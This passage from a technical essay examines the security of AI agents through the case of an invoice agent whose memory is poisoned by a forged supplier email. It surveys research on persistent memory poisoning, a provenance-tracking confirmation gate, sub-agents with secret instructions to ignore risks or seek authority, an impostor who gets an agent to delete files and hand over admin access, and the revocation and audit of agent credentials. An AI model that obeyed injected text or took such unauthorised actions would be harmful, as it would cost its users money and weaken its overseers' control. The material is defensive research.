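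The agents also copied the poison into new notes. In the untuned runs, at least some of the poison came from copies or rewritten notes in 18% to 40% of the sessions that recalled any, so deleting the original note may not remove it all. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) adds that storing and recalling information freely makes agents better at long tasks but also easier to poison.

### Tracking where text came from

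Jiang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *PerMIT*, propose a defence that doesn't depend on recognising malicious text. It trusts only what the user typed and what somebody has explicitly confirmed. The supplier's note would go through these steps:

1. The note arrives through the email tool, so the system labels it untrusted. The label stays on any summary of the note.
2. A separate model, which has no tools, searches the memory and finds the account number. The model that plans the work receives only a placeholder, which it can pass on but can't read.
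3. When the agent passes the placeholder to the payment tool, a confirmation gate displays the exact account number, its source and the user's original instruction.
4. A person or another model accepts or rejects it. Acceptance covers that exact value for that tool.

Jiang and colleagues proved two theorems about this design, and a proof-checking program verified them for the single-user version. The first is that every value reaching a sensitive tool is either exactly what the user typed or exactly what somebody confirmed for that tool. The second compares two runs with the same starting point, user input and random choices, but with different untrusted text in memory. If D is everything the gate displays, including the decisions, and B is everything the agent does, then

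D(run 1) = D(run 2) implies B(run 1) = B(run 2).

Untrusted text can therefore influence the agent only through what the gate displays. Both theorems assume that the system labels sources correctly and that the display is faithful.

The researchers tested the design on Trojan Hippo, a set of delayed memory attacks. Each cell below gives the share of attacks that succeeded, followed by a score out of 100 for how well the agent could still use its memory.

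| Setup | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GLM-5 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary searchable memory, no defence | 0%, 82 | 10%, 67 | 80%, 54 | 20%, 99 |
| PerMIT, every request accepted | 0%, 96 | 10%, 91 | 10%, 90 | 0%, 86 |
| PerMIT, the model checks requests itself | 0%, 90 | 0%, 87 | 0%, 89 | 0%, 79 |

The zeros for Claude are little evidence that the defence works, because the attacks failed against Claude even without any defence. The results for Kimi are more impressive, since attack success fell from 80% to 10% even when the gate accepted everything. Jiang and colleagues haven't yet tested attacks that adapt to the model doing the checking, so a determined attacker may still succeed where the last row shows zeros.

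The design relies heavily on the judgment of whoever decides at the gate. Confirming an account number authorises its use even if the number is wrong. The authorisation also isn't limited to a particular purpose, time or amount. If the manager accepted the false number for one payment of $1,840, the agent could use it again with the payment tool without asking.

Confirmation has failed in practice. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) describes an agent that asked for confirmation before a destructive reset and then double-checked. Both times, the answer came from the person who had requested the reset, not from the agent's owner. The paper also cites released products that ran a different action from the one the person had approved.

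### Hiding or attesting a sub-agent's identity

Proof of identity could do harm if it makes a manipulated agent more persuasive. Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*. In their setup, an orchestrator agent, which can't change files itself, assigns work to four sub-agents and decides whose answer to act on. One sub-agent has private instructions to ignore a risk, carry out an attack or seek more authority, while the other three work for the user.

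Each sub-agent has a label, which may give its model, its capability tier or whether it belongs to the orchestrator's model family. The researchers showed the orchestrator true or false labels, or hid them. They built 1,890 tasks from 30 risky situations, such as a web page containing hidden instructions. Eight models from the GPT, Kimi, GLM and MiniMax families acted as orchestrators in the agent framework OpenCode. Four of the eight also did so in each of two other frameworks, OpenClaw and Pi, for a total of 27,826 valid runs.

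Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scored the runs from 0 to 100 on eight measures, where higher scores were worse. The measures covered the quality and safety of the sub-agents' answers, undue authority, awareness of the risk, checking, response to new evidence, final harm and unfinished work.

When other evidence contradicted the risky sub-agent's advice, the orchestrator still adopted it or carried it out in 72.0% of cases on average. With the family labels reversed, that sub-agent's answer determined the action in 25.3% of tasks, up from 18.1%. Mao and colleagues attribute the increase to the labels, but the models behind the labels also change in the paired examples they print, so the labels may not explain all of it.

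They then tried three defences, using only MiniMax-M3 as the orchestrator. The scores for final harm were:

| Framework | No defence | Identity hidden | Identity attested | Check required before acting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode | 17.6 | 18.1 | 24.1 | 17.3 |
| OpenClaw | 16.7 | 14.4 | 16.9 | 17.7 |
| Pi | 20.6 | 22.1 | 23.4 | 21.6 |

Attesting identities raised final harm in all three frameworks. Hiding them improved results in 20 of the 24 combinations of framework and measure, while attesting them improved results in only 11. But hiding them also raised final harm in two of the frameworks, so it doesn't reliably prevent harm.

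The attestation was a software check that each sub-agent's provider and model were on a trusted list. It didn't examine the private instructions, so the risky sub-agent passed without misreporting its provider or model. Mao and colleagues say the extra harm occurs because attestation keeps the identity label and makes it more credible.

That is plausible, but their own scores only partly support it. In Pi, final harm rose by 2.8 points while the score for undue authority didn't change. In OpenClaw, final harm rose by 0.2 points, which could easily be chance. The results come from one orchestrator model, and the judge agreed well but not perfectly with human experts on a sample of 96 runs. The increase in OpenCode is large enough to take seriously, but the result needs to be replicated with other models.

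### A written claim and a hardware proof

An orchestrator reads an attestation result as text, along with everything else in its context. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested how models weigh such a result against a plain statement. Ten models each played a seller describing an invention to a possible buyer. The seller can safely reveal everything in a protected environment that deletes the conversation if there is no deal. A judge model scored how much each seller revealed, from 0 to 1, over 2,000 runs.

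| What the seller's context contained | Average disclosure |
|---|---|
| A statement that the environment was not protected | 0.303 |
| A statement that it was protected | 0.445 |
| The same statement and a passed attestation | 0.468 |
| The same statement and a failed attestation | 0.091 |

The unsupported statement raised disclosure by 0.142, and the passed attestation added an average of only 0.023. The effect of a pass varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6's disclosure rose from 0.237 to 0.640, while GPT-4o's fell sharply. A failed attestation reduced disclosure in all ten models.

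Bottazzi and Park conclude that models can reliably detect danger signals but can't reliably verify safety. The first claim is too strong, because the attestation was simulated and the models reacted to a true-or-false result from the tool, without detecting a failure themselves. Disclosure is also an indirect measure of trust, since a model may keep a secret for reasons other than distrust.

If a sentence in the prompt works almost as well on the model as a proof, an attacker has little need to forge the proof. Ordinary software, rather than the model, should verify the attestation and block the action if verification fails.

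### What identity can still do

Defenders of agent identity can reply that it was never meant to prove good intentions. A passport doesn't show that a traveller is honest, but border officials still find it useful. Likewise, the bank can use the invoice agent's credential to apply the right payment limit, find out which instance sent an order and block only that instance.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026) describes a design that keeps an agent's keys in hardware. It adds limited mandates signed by a person, approval of individual actions, and records linking each action to a credential and to the person who authorised it. A hijacked agent could still misuse its mandate, but it couldn't give the keys away, and the records would show whose authority it had used.

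Some manipulation works only because the agent doesn't verify who is giving it orders. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an outsider who adopted the display name of an agent's owner and opened a new private channel. The agent accepted the name and obeyed orders to shut down, delete files and hand over administrative access. Checking a cryptographic credential, or even the account's permanent ID number, would have exposed the impostor.

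This reply refutes the claim that credentials are useless, but it doesn't justify treating a valid credential as a reason to believe what an agent reports, as the orchestrators may have done.

### Combining the checks

A fuller answer to the objection would combine identity with checks on where information came from and what the agent is about to do. For the false bank details, the main candidates are:

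| Check | Effect on the wrong payment | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The bank pays only listed accounts | Refuses the payment | Somebody may add the false account to the list |
| The system tracks sources and asks for confirmation | Shows that the number came from an email | The manager may accept it |
| A rule bars payment to new details until somebody has phoned the supplier | Blocks the payment | A harmful action may break no rule |
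| A second agent or a person checks before payment | May expose the fraud | Both may rely on the same false note |

In the runs where Mao and colleagues' orchestrators consulted all four sub-agents and received contradicting evidence, the risk spread in 13.4% of tasks when the correction came before the first action and in 56.5% when it came afterwards. Once a dangerous action was complete, the harm remained in 96.1% of cases.

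Using a checker from a different model family may also help. The orchestrator still preferred the risky answer in 24.0% of tasks when the correction came from its own model family, compared with 3.3% when it came from another family. Part of that gap may be because the orchestrator had more often consulted the risky sub-agent first in the same-family cases.

Even together, these checks cover only sources and actions. *AI Identity* points out that an agent could follow every rule about its behaviour while pursuing the wrong aim, and leaves open whether anyone can ever prove intent cryptographically.

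Looking inside the model may provide some evidence of manipulation. Pulipaka and colleagues trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of six models as they read documents. Given one poisoned and one clean document, the best classifier for each model would rank the poisoned one as more suspicious 93% to 99% of the time. This method detects a known kind of attack but doesn't reveal what the agent is trying to do. It also requires access to the model's internals, which a company that rents a hosted model normally doesn't have.

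## Whether revocation works on a changing agent

Suppose the accounts manager notices the wrong payment at 09:42. The invoice agent is still running, and its next invoice comes from the same supplier. To stop the agent, the manager has to decide what to revoke, because "the agent" could mean at least six things.

### What the company could revoke

| The company revokes | What stops | What can carry on |
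|---|---|---|
| The identifier finance/invoice-agent | Every request under that name | A sub-agent with its own identifier |
| One instance | The copy that paid | A second copy that reads the same memory |
| A configuration version | Every copy with that prompt, model and tools | A copy whose prompt differs by one word |
| The payment tool | Payments through that tool | An email asking a colleague to pay |
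| The manager's permission to pay | Payments on that manager's authority | Payments under another manager's grant |
| The supplier's note in memory | Later use of that note | A summary or new note that repeats it |

Revoking only the instance would be a mistake if a second copy shares its memory, because that copy could pay the same false account. Withdrawing permission to pay is the surest way to protect the money, but the agent could still email the false account number to someone else.

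Revoking a single instance works well when each instance has its own identity. In *Optional Traps* (2026), a group of attacking agents and one legitimate agent used a service that offered fake credentials as bait. The service revoked three attackers, each on its first use of the bait, and refused their 58 later requests while other agents kept their access. In another run, it revoked the legitimate agent, which had the correct key in its prompt but chose the "leaked" one. Because revoking a single instance can still cut off a legitimate agent, the operator needs a way to reverse it.

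### Waiting for credentials to expire

The simplest way to revoke access is to issue short-lived credentials and stop renewing them. Nobody has to notify the bank, but the agent keeps its access until its last credential expires.

Carleton's draft relies on this method alone. To retire an agent, the platform stops signing messages about it. In the draft's example a signed message lasts 300 seconds. If we assume that an access token lasts 600 seconds, the worst case looks like this:

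1. At 09:41:59 the platform signs a message for the invoice agent.
2. At 09:42:00 the platform retires the agent and signs nothing more.
3. At 09:46:58, just before the message expires, somebody presents it to the authorisation server, which issues an access token.
4. The access token works until 09:56:58.

Access can therefore continue for up to 300 + 600 = 900 seconds after retirement. That allows 150 more tool calls at one every six seconds, or 900 at one per second. The limit holds only because Carleton forbids refresh tokens, which would let the holder get new access tokens without a new signed message.

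A platform that hosts the agent can also switch off its program, which stops the agent from making those calls. The 900 seconds matter most if somebody has copied the signed message or the token, because under the current draft anyone who holds the message can use it.

SPIRE certificates last one hour by default, so one renewed at 09:30 would stay valid until 10:30, long enough for 480 calls at the slower rate. Shorter lifetimes reduce this exposure but make agents depend more on the issuer. If credentials last five minutes, a ten-minute outage at the issuer stops every agent.

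Carleton acknowledges that there is no signal yet to notify an authorisation server that an identifier is permanently retired, and that neighbouring systems have the same gap. The server stops receiving messages about the agent, as it would if the agent were idle.

### Revocation lists

An issuer can also publish a signed list of the credentials it has revoked. The bank downloads the list at intervals and checks each credential against its latest copy. If the bank downloads it every hour on the hour, it keeps accepting a credential revoked at 09:42 until 10:00. An hourly list is little use for credentials that last five minutes, because most expire before the next list appears.

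A list of certificates also can't record a partial withdrawal of permissions. The manager may want the agent to keep reading the ledger but stop paying suppliers, and revoking its certificate would stop both.

### Asking the issuer at each use

Under a third method, each time the agent makes a request, the bank sends the token to the authorisation server to check whether it is still valid. Revocation then takes effect at the next request. But every request depends on the server, and the server's operator can see when and where the agent works. If the server doesn't respond, the bank must either refuse legitimate payments or accept a token that may no longer be valid. Some services save time by storing the result for a while, which brings back some of the delay before revocation takes effect.

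Surapani and colleagues describe OAuth token revocability as "deployment-dependent". A company therefore can't assume that revoking a token at the authorisation server immediately stops it from working everywhere.

Patil (2026), in *SentinelAgent*, proposes matching the checks to the risk of each action. Before an agent makes a payment or deletes a record, a central service must approve the action. For reading personal data, the agent checks for revocation at a fixed interval, called a heartbeat. For public data, the operator only audits the agent's actions later. With a heartbeat of h seconds and r calls per second, a revoked agent can make at most about h × r more calls to read personal data. A 30-second heartbeat and one call every six seconds would allow five. (Patil's printed formula multiplies the interval by itself, but the explanation uses the rate of calls.) This is a good compromise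 for the invoice agent, since a few extra ledger lookups do far less harm than one extra payment.

### Pushed signals

The issuer can instead tell services about a revocation as soon as it happens. In September 2025 the OpenID Foundation (2025), which develops identity standards, gave final approval to the Shared Signals Framework, a standard for sending security notices between companies. It also approved the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), which defines notices about changes to sessions and credentials.

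Slides from FOSDEM, an open-source software conference, set out the parts of a notice. For the invoice agent, the process would go roughly as follows:

1. The bank subscribes to notices from the company's identity system.
2. At 09:42 the manager ends the agent's session.
3. The identity system creates a signed message that gives the type of event and its subject, here the session.
4. It pushes the message to the bank, or holds it until the bank asks for new messages.
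5. The bank verifies the signature, finds the session and ends it.

A sender can create a message some time after the event it reports. In one example in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025), the sender creates the message 168 seconds after the session ended. The figures are only illustrative, but an agent could make many calls in that time.

CAEP has eight types of event, including a revoked session, a changed credential, a changed claim in a token, and a new risk level of low, medium or high. None is specific to a change of prompt, tool or model, but a company could report some of those changes indirectly. For example, if the agent's token names its model, the event for a changed claim could give the new name, unless the provider changed the model without renaming it.

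The OpenID Foundation's *CAEP Interoperability Profile* (2026) sets minimum features for products that exchange these notices. It describes how to use them for revoked sessions, changed credentials and changes in a device's compliance with policy, but doesn't require products to support every use. A company should therefore check that the bank handles a particular type of notice before relying on it.

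In the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues say that a recipient should reduce access after a relevant signal, for instance by ending sessions, discarding stored tokens, cutting privileges or checking its policy again. It must enforce the change "without undue delay" and must not keep using stored tokens or decisions that are no longer valid. These rules are sensible, but the draft sets no time limit and makes subscribing to signals optional, so a bank that never subscribes won't receive any.

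### A signal can arrive without stopping anything

*Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt* (Liu, Yu and Zhang, 2026) divides a revocation into six stages. The paper's gateways are programs that stand between agents and tools and decide which calls to allow.

1. The issuer records the revocation.
2. The sender queues a signed notice.
3. The receiver acknowledges the notice.
4. The receiver verifies and stores it.
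5. Every gateway starts refusing the revoked authority and confirms this.
6. No revoked action takes effect during a stated period.

They tested what happens when the process fails after the fourth stage. Their system had 16 cloud machines, with eight gateways and two receivers that each served four of them. An identity server sent both receivers CAEP's notice of a revoked session. In each of 30 rounds, the researchers blocked one receiver's connection to its gateways. The receiver still acknowledged and stored the notice, so the identity server counted it as delivered. Of the 225 calls in total, 112 went to that receiver's four gateways, which allowed them all, and every one wrote a file or a database row. After the researchers removed the block and the notice reached the gateways, the gateways refused all 225 calls. A repeat on separate machines gave the same counts.

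The share of about one half reflects how the researchers divided the calls between receivers, so it isn't an estimate of how often revocation fails in practice. The test does show that an acknowledgement is poor evidence of enforcement.

Liu and colleagues also tested an agent that chose its own next step after each result. When the notice reached the gateways, the gateways refused all 31 calls the agent made afterwards. When the notice reached only the receivers, the agent made 344 further calls, and 145 changes to files or data took effect.

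If receivers poll for notices, a gateway keeps allowing calls until its receiver next polls. Polling also wouldn't have fixed the blocked delivery, because the notice had already been acknowledged and the identity server no longer had it queued. The company needs confirmation from whichever part of the bank releases the money, and the bank's messaging system can't provide that on its own.

### Revoking sub-agents

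Revoking the invoice agent should normally also stop the sub-agents that work under its authority. In Patil's design, the central service signs every delegation token, and each token contains a hash of the one above it. When the service detects a violation, it revokes the violating agent's token and all the tokens below it, sends signals and records the whole chain. If the checking sub-agent commits the violation, the invoice agent keeps its token.

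Revoking a chain of two tokens took 0.009 milliseconds in Patil's prototype. A program explored about 2.7 million possible states and found no violation of the design's containment rule. In a set of 516 scenarios, the prototype caught all 150 attacks and blocked none of the 366 harmless scenarios.

That perfect score is weak evidence that revocation works. Most of the attacks involved forbidden tool calls or outputs, which other checks caught, and Patil acknowledges designing both the benchmark and the defence. The 0.009 milliseconds is the time to revoke two tokens inside the prototype, where no remote service had to be notified.

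Patil also identifies the central service as a single point of trust. If agents can't reach it, Patil suggests they could work from stored permissions for a limited time. An agent revoked during the outage could keep working until that time ran out.

The design works less well across organisations. Suppose the sub-agent has exchanged its token for one from a credit agency to look up the supplier's finances. The company can revoke the token it issued, but the agency's token may keep working until it expires unless the agency also revokes it. Surapani and colleagues list how quickly partners learn about a revocation as an unresolved question.

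A cascade can also cut off too many agents. Suppose the company's purchasing agent uses the same checking agent under a separate delegation. Revoking everything below the invoice agent would stop the purchasing agent's checks as well. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose access:

T = reach(G) − reach(G without e)

G is the network of delegations, e is the withdrawn delegation, and reach gives the agents that have a path of valid delegations from a trusted starting point. The checking agent still has a path through the purchasing agent, so T is empty and no agent loses access. If the company withdraws both delegations at once, no path remains and T contains the checking agent. Software that worked out each withdrawal separately and combined the results would miss this loss of access, because each withdrawal alone gives an empty set.

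In 13 of the 25 combinations of workflow and input the researchers tested, at least one agent had several parents, and in eight an agent served more than one organisation. Their method preserved the shared agent in all 320 cases where a simple cascade would have cut it off. Under this method, any one delegation is enough, so a task that needs approval from two managers would require a different rule. The method also determines only who should lose access, and another system must deliver that decision.

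### Renewal and new names

Automatic renewal can undo a revocation. Suppose the company cancels the invoice agent's 09:30 certificate at 09:42 but leaves the agent's entry in SPIRE's register. The agent's process still has the right properties, so SPIRE would replace the one-hour certificate at about 10:00, and the agent would have a valid certificate again. Kasselman and colleagues value automatic renewal because it prevents downtime, but the manager now wants the agent to stop. The company should remove the register entry first and then cancel the existing credentials. If it canceled the credentials first, the agent could obtain a new certificate before the entry was removed.

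A new identifier can also defeat a ban, because Carleton's draft requires authorisation servers to accept new identifiers from an approved platform. If the bank bans the invoice agent, somebody at the company could create another agent with the same prompt, tools and memory under a new identifier. If the bank grants permissions based on claims such as "finance", the new agent could get the old one's access within minutes.

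The bank could respond by blocking the company's issuer, which would stop all of that company's agents but no other customer's, because Carleton requires a separate issuer for each customer. It could ban the configuration's hash, but a one-word edit to the prompt would evade the ban. It could also give every new identifier a low payment limit at first. That would slow down honest new agents, but it seems the best of these options because the bank wouldn't need to recognise the old agent.

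An honest operator can cause the same problem by restoring a backup. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes a central ledger that records each version's parent and gives it a new sequence number, even if its files exactly match an earlier version. If the company restored the invoice agent's files from 09:00, the agent would not recover a permission the company had since revoked or a budget it had already spent. A descendant that was offline during the revocation would lose access at its next controlled action. To continue, it would need a new grant from an authority outside the revoked line.

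The prototype gave the expected answer in all 32 test cases. But its guarantees depend on a complete record of which version came from which, and an operator who wants to evade a ban can register a copy of the banned agent as unrelated. The bank would have to restrict the company itself to stop such an operator.

### Actions already under way

Revocation may also come too late for work the agent has already handed over. The bank could have accepted the payment order at 09:40 and queued it for 09:50. Revoking the agent's token at 09:42 would not stop the payment if the queue never checks the token again.

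Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, explain why the usual signs of success are not enough. A reply to a cancellation request shows only that a service accepted or attempted it. Stopping the agent's program doesn't remove jobs that it has queued elsewhere, and revoking its token may leave other credentials that it obtained with that token. They propose a fuller procedure:

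1. The company withdraws the original authority, so nobody can issue new permissions under it.
2. Each service installs a block at the point where an action becomes final. For the bank, this is the release of the money.
3. Each service lists the actions that it accepted before the block, along with any jobs or messages still outstanding.
4. A verifier compares the lists and reports that the old authority can have no further effect, that some work is still live, or that the evidence is insufficient.

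The third answer matters because a service that doesn't respond may still have a payment pending. Work that also has valid authority from another source can continue, but only after the service records that the work now relies on that authority alone.

In their small test, which used no real providers, a scheduled action still went through in two runs where only the task was cancelled and in one where only the authority was withdrawn. The service rejected the action in two runs that combined the withdrawal with a block at the service. A block like this could stop the payment before 09:50. After that, the company would have to ask for the money back.

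### Registered, active, suspended and retired

An operator also has to record what has happened to the agent as a whole. Surapani and colleagues use four states:

- A registered agent has a record with an owner, a purpose and a list of permitted tools.
- An active agent can obtain credentials and work.
- A suspended agent has lost its access but may get it back.
- A retired agent will not return.

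These descriptions are partly an interpretation, because the states are named but not all defined in detail. For the invoice agent, the manager should choose suspension at 09:42. The company can then disable the agent's credentials, find the false note and any copies, and decide whether to reactivate the agent. Suspension would also have suited the legitimate agent in *Optional Traps*, which took the bait but wasn't an attacker.

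Retirement should end an agent's access without deleting its record. Surapani and colleagues want the record to survive so that nobody can later deny what the agent did. For security, an authorisation server following Carleton's draft should also keep its record of a banned identifier. Without that record, the identifier would look new, and the server would have to accept it again if the platform signed another message for it. The issuer also needs the record to make sure that it never gives the old identifier to a different agent.

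### Which view supports which revocation

| View of identity | What it helps to revoke | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Issued identifier | Everything under one name, or one instance if each has its own | The agent can return under a new name |
| Configuration | A version or tool, across every copy that uses it | A small edit escapes a ban |
| Attested running state | Access for a machine that no longer runs approved software | A poisoned memory can pass the check |
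| Behaviour | Nothing directly, but it can supply a reason for suspension | An honest agent can look like an attacker |
| Delegated authority | A permission and everything that depends on it | Accepted work may still go ahead |

The configuration view is much better at approving versions than at banning them. A one-word edit changes the agent's hash, which removes its access if the bank accepts only listed hashes but restores a banned agent's access if the bank bans listed hashes. None of the views provides a way to revoke a memory, so the company needs a record of where each note came from and which later notes repeat it.

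The company should first withdraw the permission to pay that the manager delegated to the invoice agent. This affects every copy that relies on the permission, whatever its prompt or model, and leaves the ledger and email tools available for the investigation. The company should then suspend the agent's identifier to stop renewals, and ask the bank to hold any payment orders it has already accepted. It should clean the agent's memory before reactivating it, or the agent could get a valid new permission and pay the same wrong account again.

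## Who is accountable for an action after the agent has changed

Once the company has stopped the invoice agent, it has to work out who should bear the $1,840 loss. An investigator needs to know who delegated the task, which instance sent the order, and which prompt, tools, model and memory that instance was using at 09:40.

The agent's identifier lets the investigator join the different parties' records, but it can't show what changed between 09:00 and 09:40.

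The investigator needs the agent's configuration at the time of each action. A hash of the final configuration can mislead them, because it leaves out any tool the company has since removed and may include tools added after the action. For example, a hash from 09:42 would include the payment tool, which the agent didn't yet have when it sent an email at 09:03.

### The record of one payment

In the July text of the AIMS draft, Kasselman and colleagues list seven things that audit records must contain at a minimum. For the wrong payment, they might look like this:

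| Required field | Entry | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Authenticated agent identifier | finance/invoice-agent | Which copy acted, if several share the identifier |
| Person or system the agent acted for | The accounts manager | What the manager asked for |
| Resource or tool | The bank's payment service | Which version of the payment tool the agent used |
| Action and decision | Pay $1,840 to the new account; allowed | Why the agent chose that account |
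| Time and request number | 09:40:00, request 7731 | Whether the bank's clock agrees with the company's |
| Posture assessment or risk state behind the decision | Passed at 09:30 | What changed after 09:30 |
| Revocations and other remedies, with their cause | Permission to pay withdrawn at 09:42 after a wrong payment | Whether other payments were already waiting |

The revocation would be a separate entry, with the request number linking it to the payment. Kasselman and colleagues also advise services to log a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself, so that a thief who reads the log can't use the token.

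The list works well for establishing who had access and on whose authority, but it has no field for the prompt, tools, model or memory. A company could put a configuration hash in the posture field, but that field is for whatever influenced the decision to allow the request, and the bank may have allowed the payment without considering the prompt.

*Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026), guidance from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, fills some of these gaps. It recommends giving each running instance its own identity and recording code and model versions, so that investigators can tie behaviour to a particular state of the agent. It also recommends logging the reason for each significant action, the permissions used and the version of the policy that applied. An organisation should then be able to "prove control on demand", meaning it can use its logs to show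 which agents were active in a given period, what they could do, whom they acted for and what justified each decision.

The guidance includes a worked example of an invoice agent, with a sample rule that allows payments of up to 5,000 to an approved supplier if the risk score is below 70. The example's logs would cover both the agent's requests and updates to the agent, which the investigator needs. But even this guidance has no field for the notes the agent had recalled from memory when it acted, which are probably the most useful information for investigating the wrong payment.

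### Recovering the configuration at 09:40

The program can record an agent's configuration over time by saving a full description with every action, or by saving the starting configuration and logging each later change. With a log of changes, the investigator can reconstruct the configuration at 09:40 by starting with the one from 09:00 and applying each change up to 09:40 in order.

The log of changes takes less space and shows when each change happened, but one missing entry makes every later reconstruction wrong. If nobody logs the payment tool at 09:10, the investigator will reconstruct an agent with two tools for the rest of the morning.

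Using both methods solves most of this problem. The program logs each change and attaches a hash of the current configuration to every action. The investigator rebuilds the 09:40 configuration from the log, hashes it and compares the result with the hash attached to the payment. If they differ, the log is incomplete or wrong. This check can't reveal a change the program missed, such as a new model under the same name, M1.

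A hash is also useless without the content it refers to, so the company has to keep each version of the prompt, each tool definition and each stored note, including those since deleted from the agent's working memory. For the payment, the most valuable additions to the minimum list would be the instance, the prompt version, the tool list, the model version the provider reported, and the notes and summary in the model's context at the time.

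### Logs that reveal edits

The company writes many of these entries itself and may later wish that some of them were different. A hash-linked log makes edits visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it:

entry hash = H(contents of this entry || hash of the previous entry)

If somebody rewrites the entry for the supplier's note, its hash no longer matches the value in the next entry. They have to recompute every later entry to hide the edit.

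*Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026), another IETF draft, builds what it calls an evidence layer from such entries. Each entry has a sequence number, a time, the agent's identifier, and separate hashes of the request and response. A third "binding" hash joins the request and response so that nobody can replace either one unnoticed.

The draft is inconsistent about how entries are linked. In one place, each entry stores the previous entry's full hash. Elsewhere, it stores only the previous binding hash, which doesn't cover the time or the agent's identifier. In that case, unless a signature also protected the identifier, somebody could change it to blame a different agent for an old action, then recompute that entry's own hash without breaking the link to the next entry. An implementer should use the full hash.

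Sharif describes this kind of evidence as verifiable without trusting whoever produced it. This is true of a file that anyone can hash again, but not of the claim that a request took place, because a dishonest program can hash a request it never sent. Sharif does acknowledge that the hashes don't prove that an action was authorised, that the agent was legitimate or that the principal wanted the result.

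A company that holds the only copy of its log can also recompute the whole chain. Sharif therefore recommends giving the latest hash to an outside witness, such as a time-stamping service, at regular intervals. If the company does this every hour on the hour, it still has from 09:42 until 10:00 to rewrite the entries about the wrong payment.

### Two signatures on each entry

Zhou's interaction ledger makes records harder to rewrite by having both sides sign them. Each record contains the details needed for replay verification, names the sender and receiver, and includes hashes of their certificates, the agent's tool list and the previous record. When the mail server delivers the supplier's note, it and the invoice agent would both sign the record. The agent's operator can't later substitute a more convincing note, and the mail server's operator can't deny delivering the original.

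An investigation of the payment would have five steps:

1. The investigator finds the records that lead up to the payment.
2. Software checks their signatures and the links between them.
3. The parties hand over the original messages, and the investigator compares them with the hashes.
4. The investigator looks up the certificates that the agents held at the time, using the hashes in the records.
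5. Where possible, the investigator reruns the declared model on the recorded input.

The fourth step avoids the problem of a final configuration hash because each record points to the certificate that was valid when the action occurred.

When Zhou tested the ledger with real model calls, its checks caught an altered record because the change broke the chain. OpenTelemetry, the industry's usual format for recording what software does, didn't reveal the same change because its entries have no such links or signatures. In an automated test, the signatures settled a dispute in which agents blamed one another. Zhou also used a public set of 10,796 traces from an NVIDIA research assistant under 22 kinds of attack, and reports that the ledger's hashes would let an investigator find the step at which malicious text entered. The ledger doesn't stop the agent from acting on that text, so it helps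 only after such an attack.

The cost is small. A record takes about 250 bytes, and checking 100,000 of them took 3.46 seconds.

The harder problem is making sure the records exist. Zhou's version relies on a central operator not to leave any out, and Zhou shows that a single missing record breaks the trail for everything after it. Signing also requires keys at both ends, and few of today's tool servers could sign their half of a record. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 tool servers in April and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic identity checks, message signing or protection against replayed messages.

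Some changes involve no other party. When the agent replaces its older context with a summary, for example, the only signature available is the agent's own. Verifiable execution traces could later prove what text the agent sent to the model, but not what the summary left out.

### The AUDIT proposal

The wrong payment involves at least four organisations, and their logs may use different formats and request numbers. In May 2026, *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026) proposed that the IETF develop common records for such cases. The IETF declined on 6 July, according to its history of the request. Flanagan attended an exploratory AUDIT session at the IETF's San Francisco meeting in November.

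The design behind it comes from *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026), which gives the example of a user who asks for a cheap flight and receives a business-class ticket that can't be cancelled. The user's agent dealt with a booking agency's agent, which dealt with an airline's agent. Unless the three agents' records are linked, the user can't tell which agent went wrong or whom to ask for a refund.

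Under their design, each party records what it did itself, and all the parties pass along a shared trace number. There are four kinds of record, shown here with examples from the invoice case:

| Record | Example |
|---|---|
| Interaction | The manager's instruction to handle the morning's invoices |
| Action | The bank's own account of the payment order it received |
| Delegation | The invoice agent's grant of limited access to the sub-agent |
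| Authorisation transition | Permission to pay, granted at 09:10 and withdrawn at 09:42 |

The authorisation records let an auditor work out which permissions applied at any moment. The draft has no equivalent record for a change of prompt or model, although an action record can include attestation of the configuration that was running. A natural extension would be a fifth kind of record for configuration changes.

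The best feature of this design is that it asks the bank for its own record. The company can't alter that record, which describes the order the bank received rather than the order the agent's program reported sending. Kühlewind and Birkholz also want someone independent of the agent to keep the audit records. They admit that the design fails if a service refuses to record what happened or all the parties collude. The exact formats don't exist yet.

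### The wrong payment in six entries

Suppose the companies did keep good records. The investigator could then put the six changes in order and see who controlled each one.

| Time | Log entry | Who controlled the change |
|---|---|---|
| 09:05 | The email tool's description changes from text A to text B | The owner of the tool server |
| 09:10 | The agent connects to the payment tool | The company, which allowed the connection |
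| 09:16 | The agent stores an email containing new bank details | The sender wrote it; the company set the rules for memory |
| 09:22 | The agent replaces older context with a summary | The maker of the agent software, and the company if it chose the settings |
| 09:27 | The agent starts a sub-agent that can read one supplier's record | The company, through the limits it set for the agent |
| 09:35 | The provider replaces the model behind the name M1 | The model provider |

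The company could write the entries from 09:10 to 09:27 from its own systems. It depends on its client fetching the tool list again for the first entry, and on the model provider for the last.

Suppose the saved messages show that the account number in the payment order matches the one in the email. They also show that the manager wrote "Phone the supplier before using new bank details" at 09:01, and that the summary at 09:22 left out that instruction. The sub-agent reported that the supplier was a registered company, which was true but irrelevant. The investigator then has a convincing account of where the number came from and why nobody phoned.

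The log still can't show what would have happened without a particular change. To find out, the company could rerun the task many times with that change undone. Imagine that 90 of 100 runs end in a payment to the wrong account with all six changes in place. None do without the email, none without the payment tool, and only five with the missing instruction restored. Undoing any one of those three changes would have prevented most or all of the wrong payments, so it makes no sense to divide the cause into percentages that add up to 100. If the provider no longer offers the old M1, nobody can test the effect of changing the model.

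### Influence and justification

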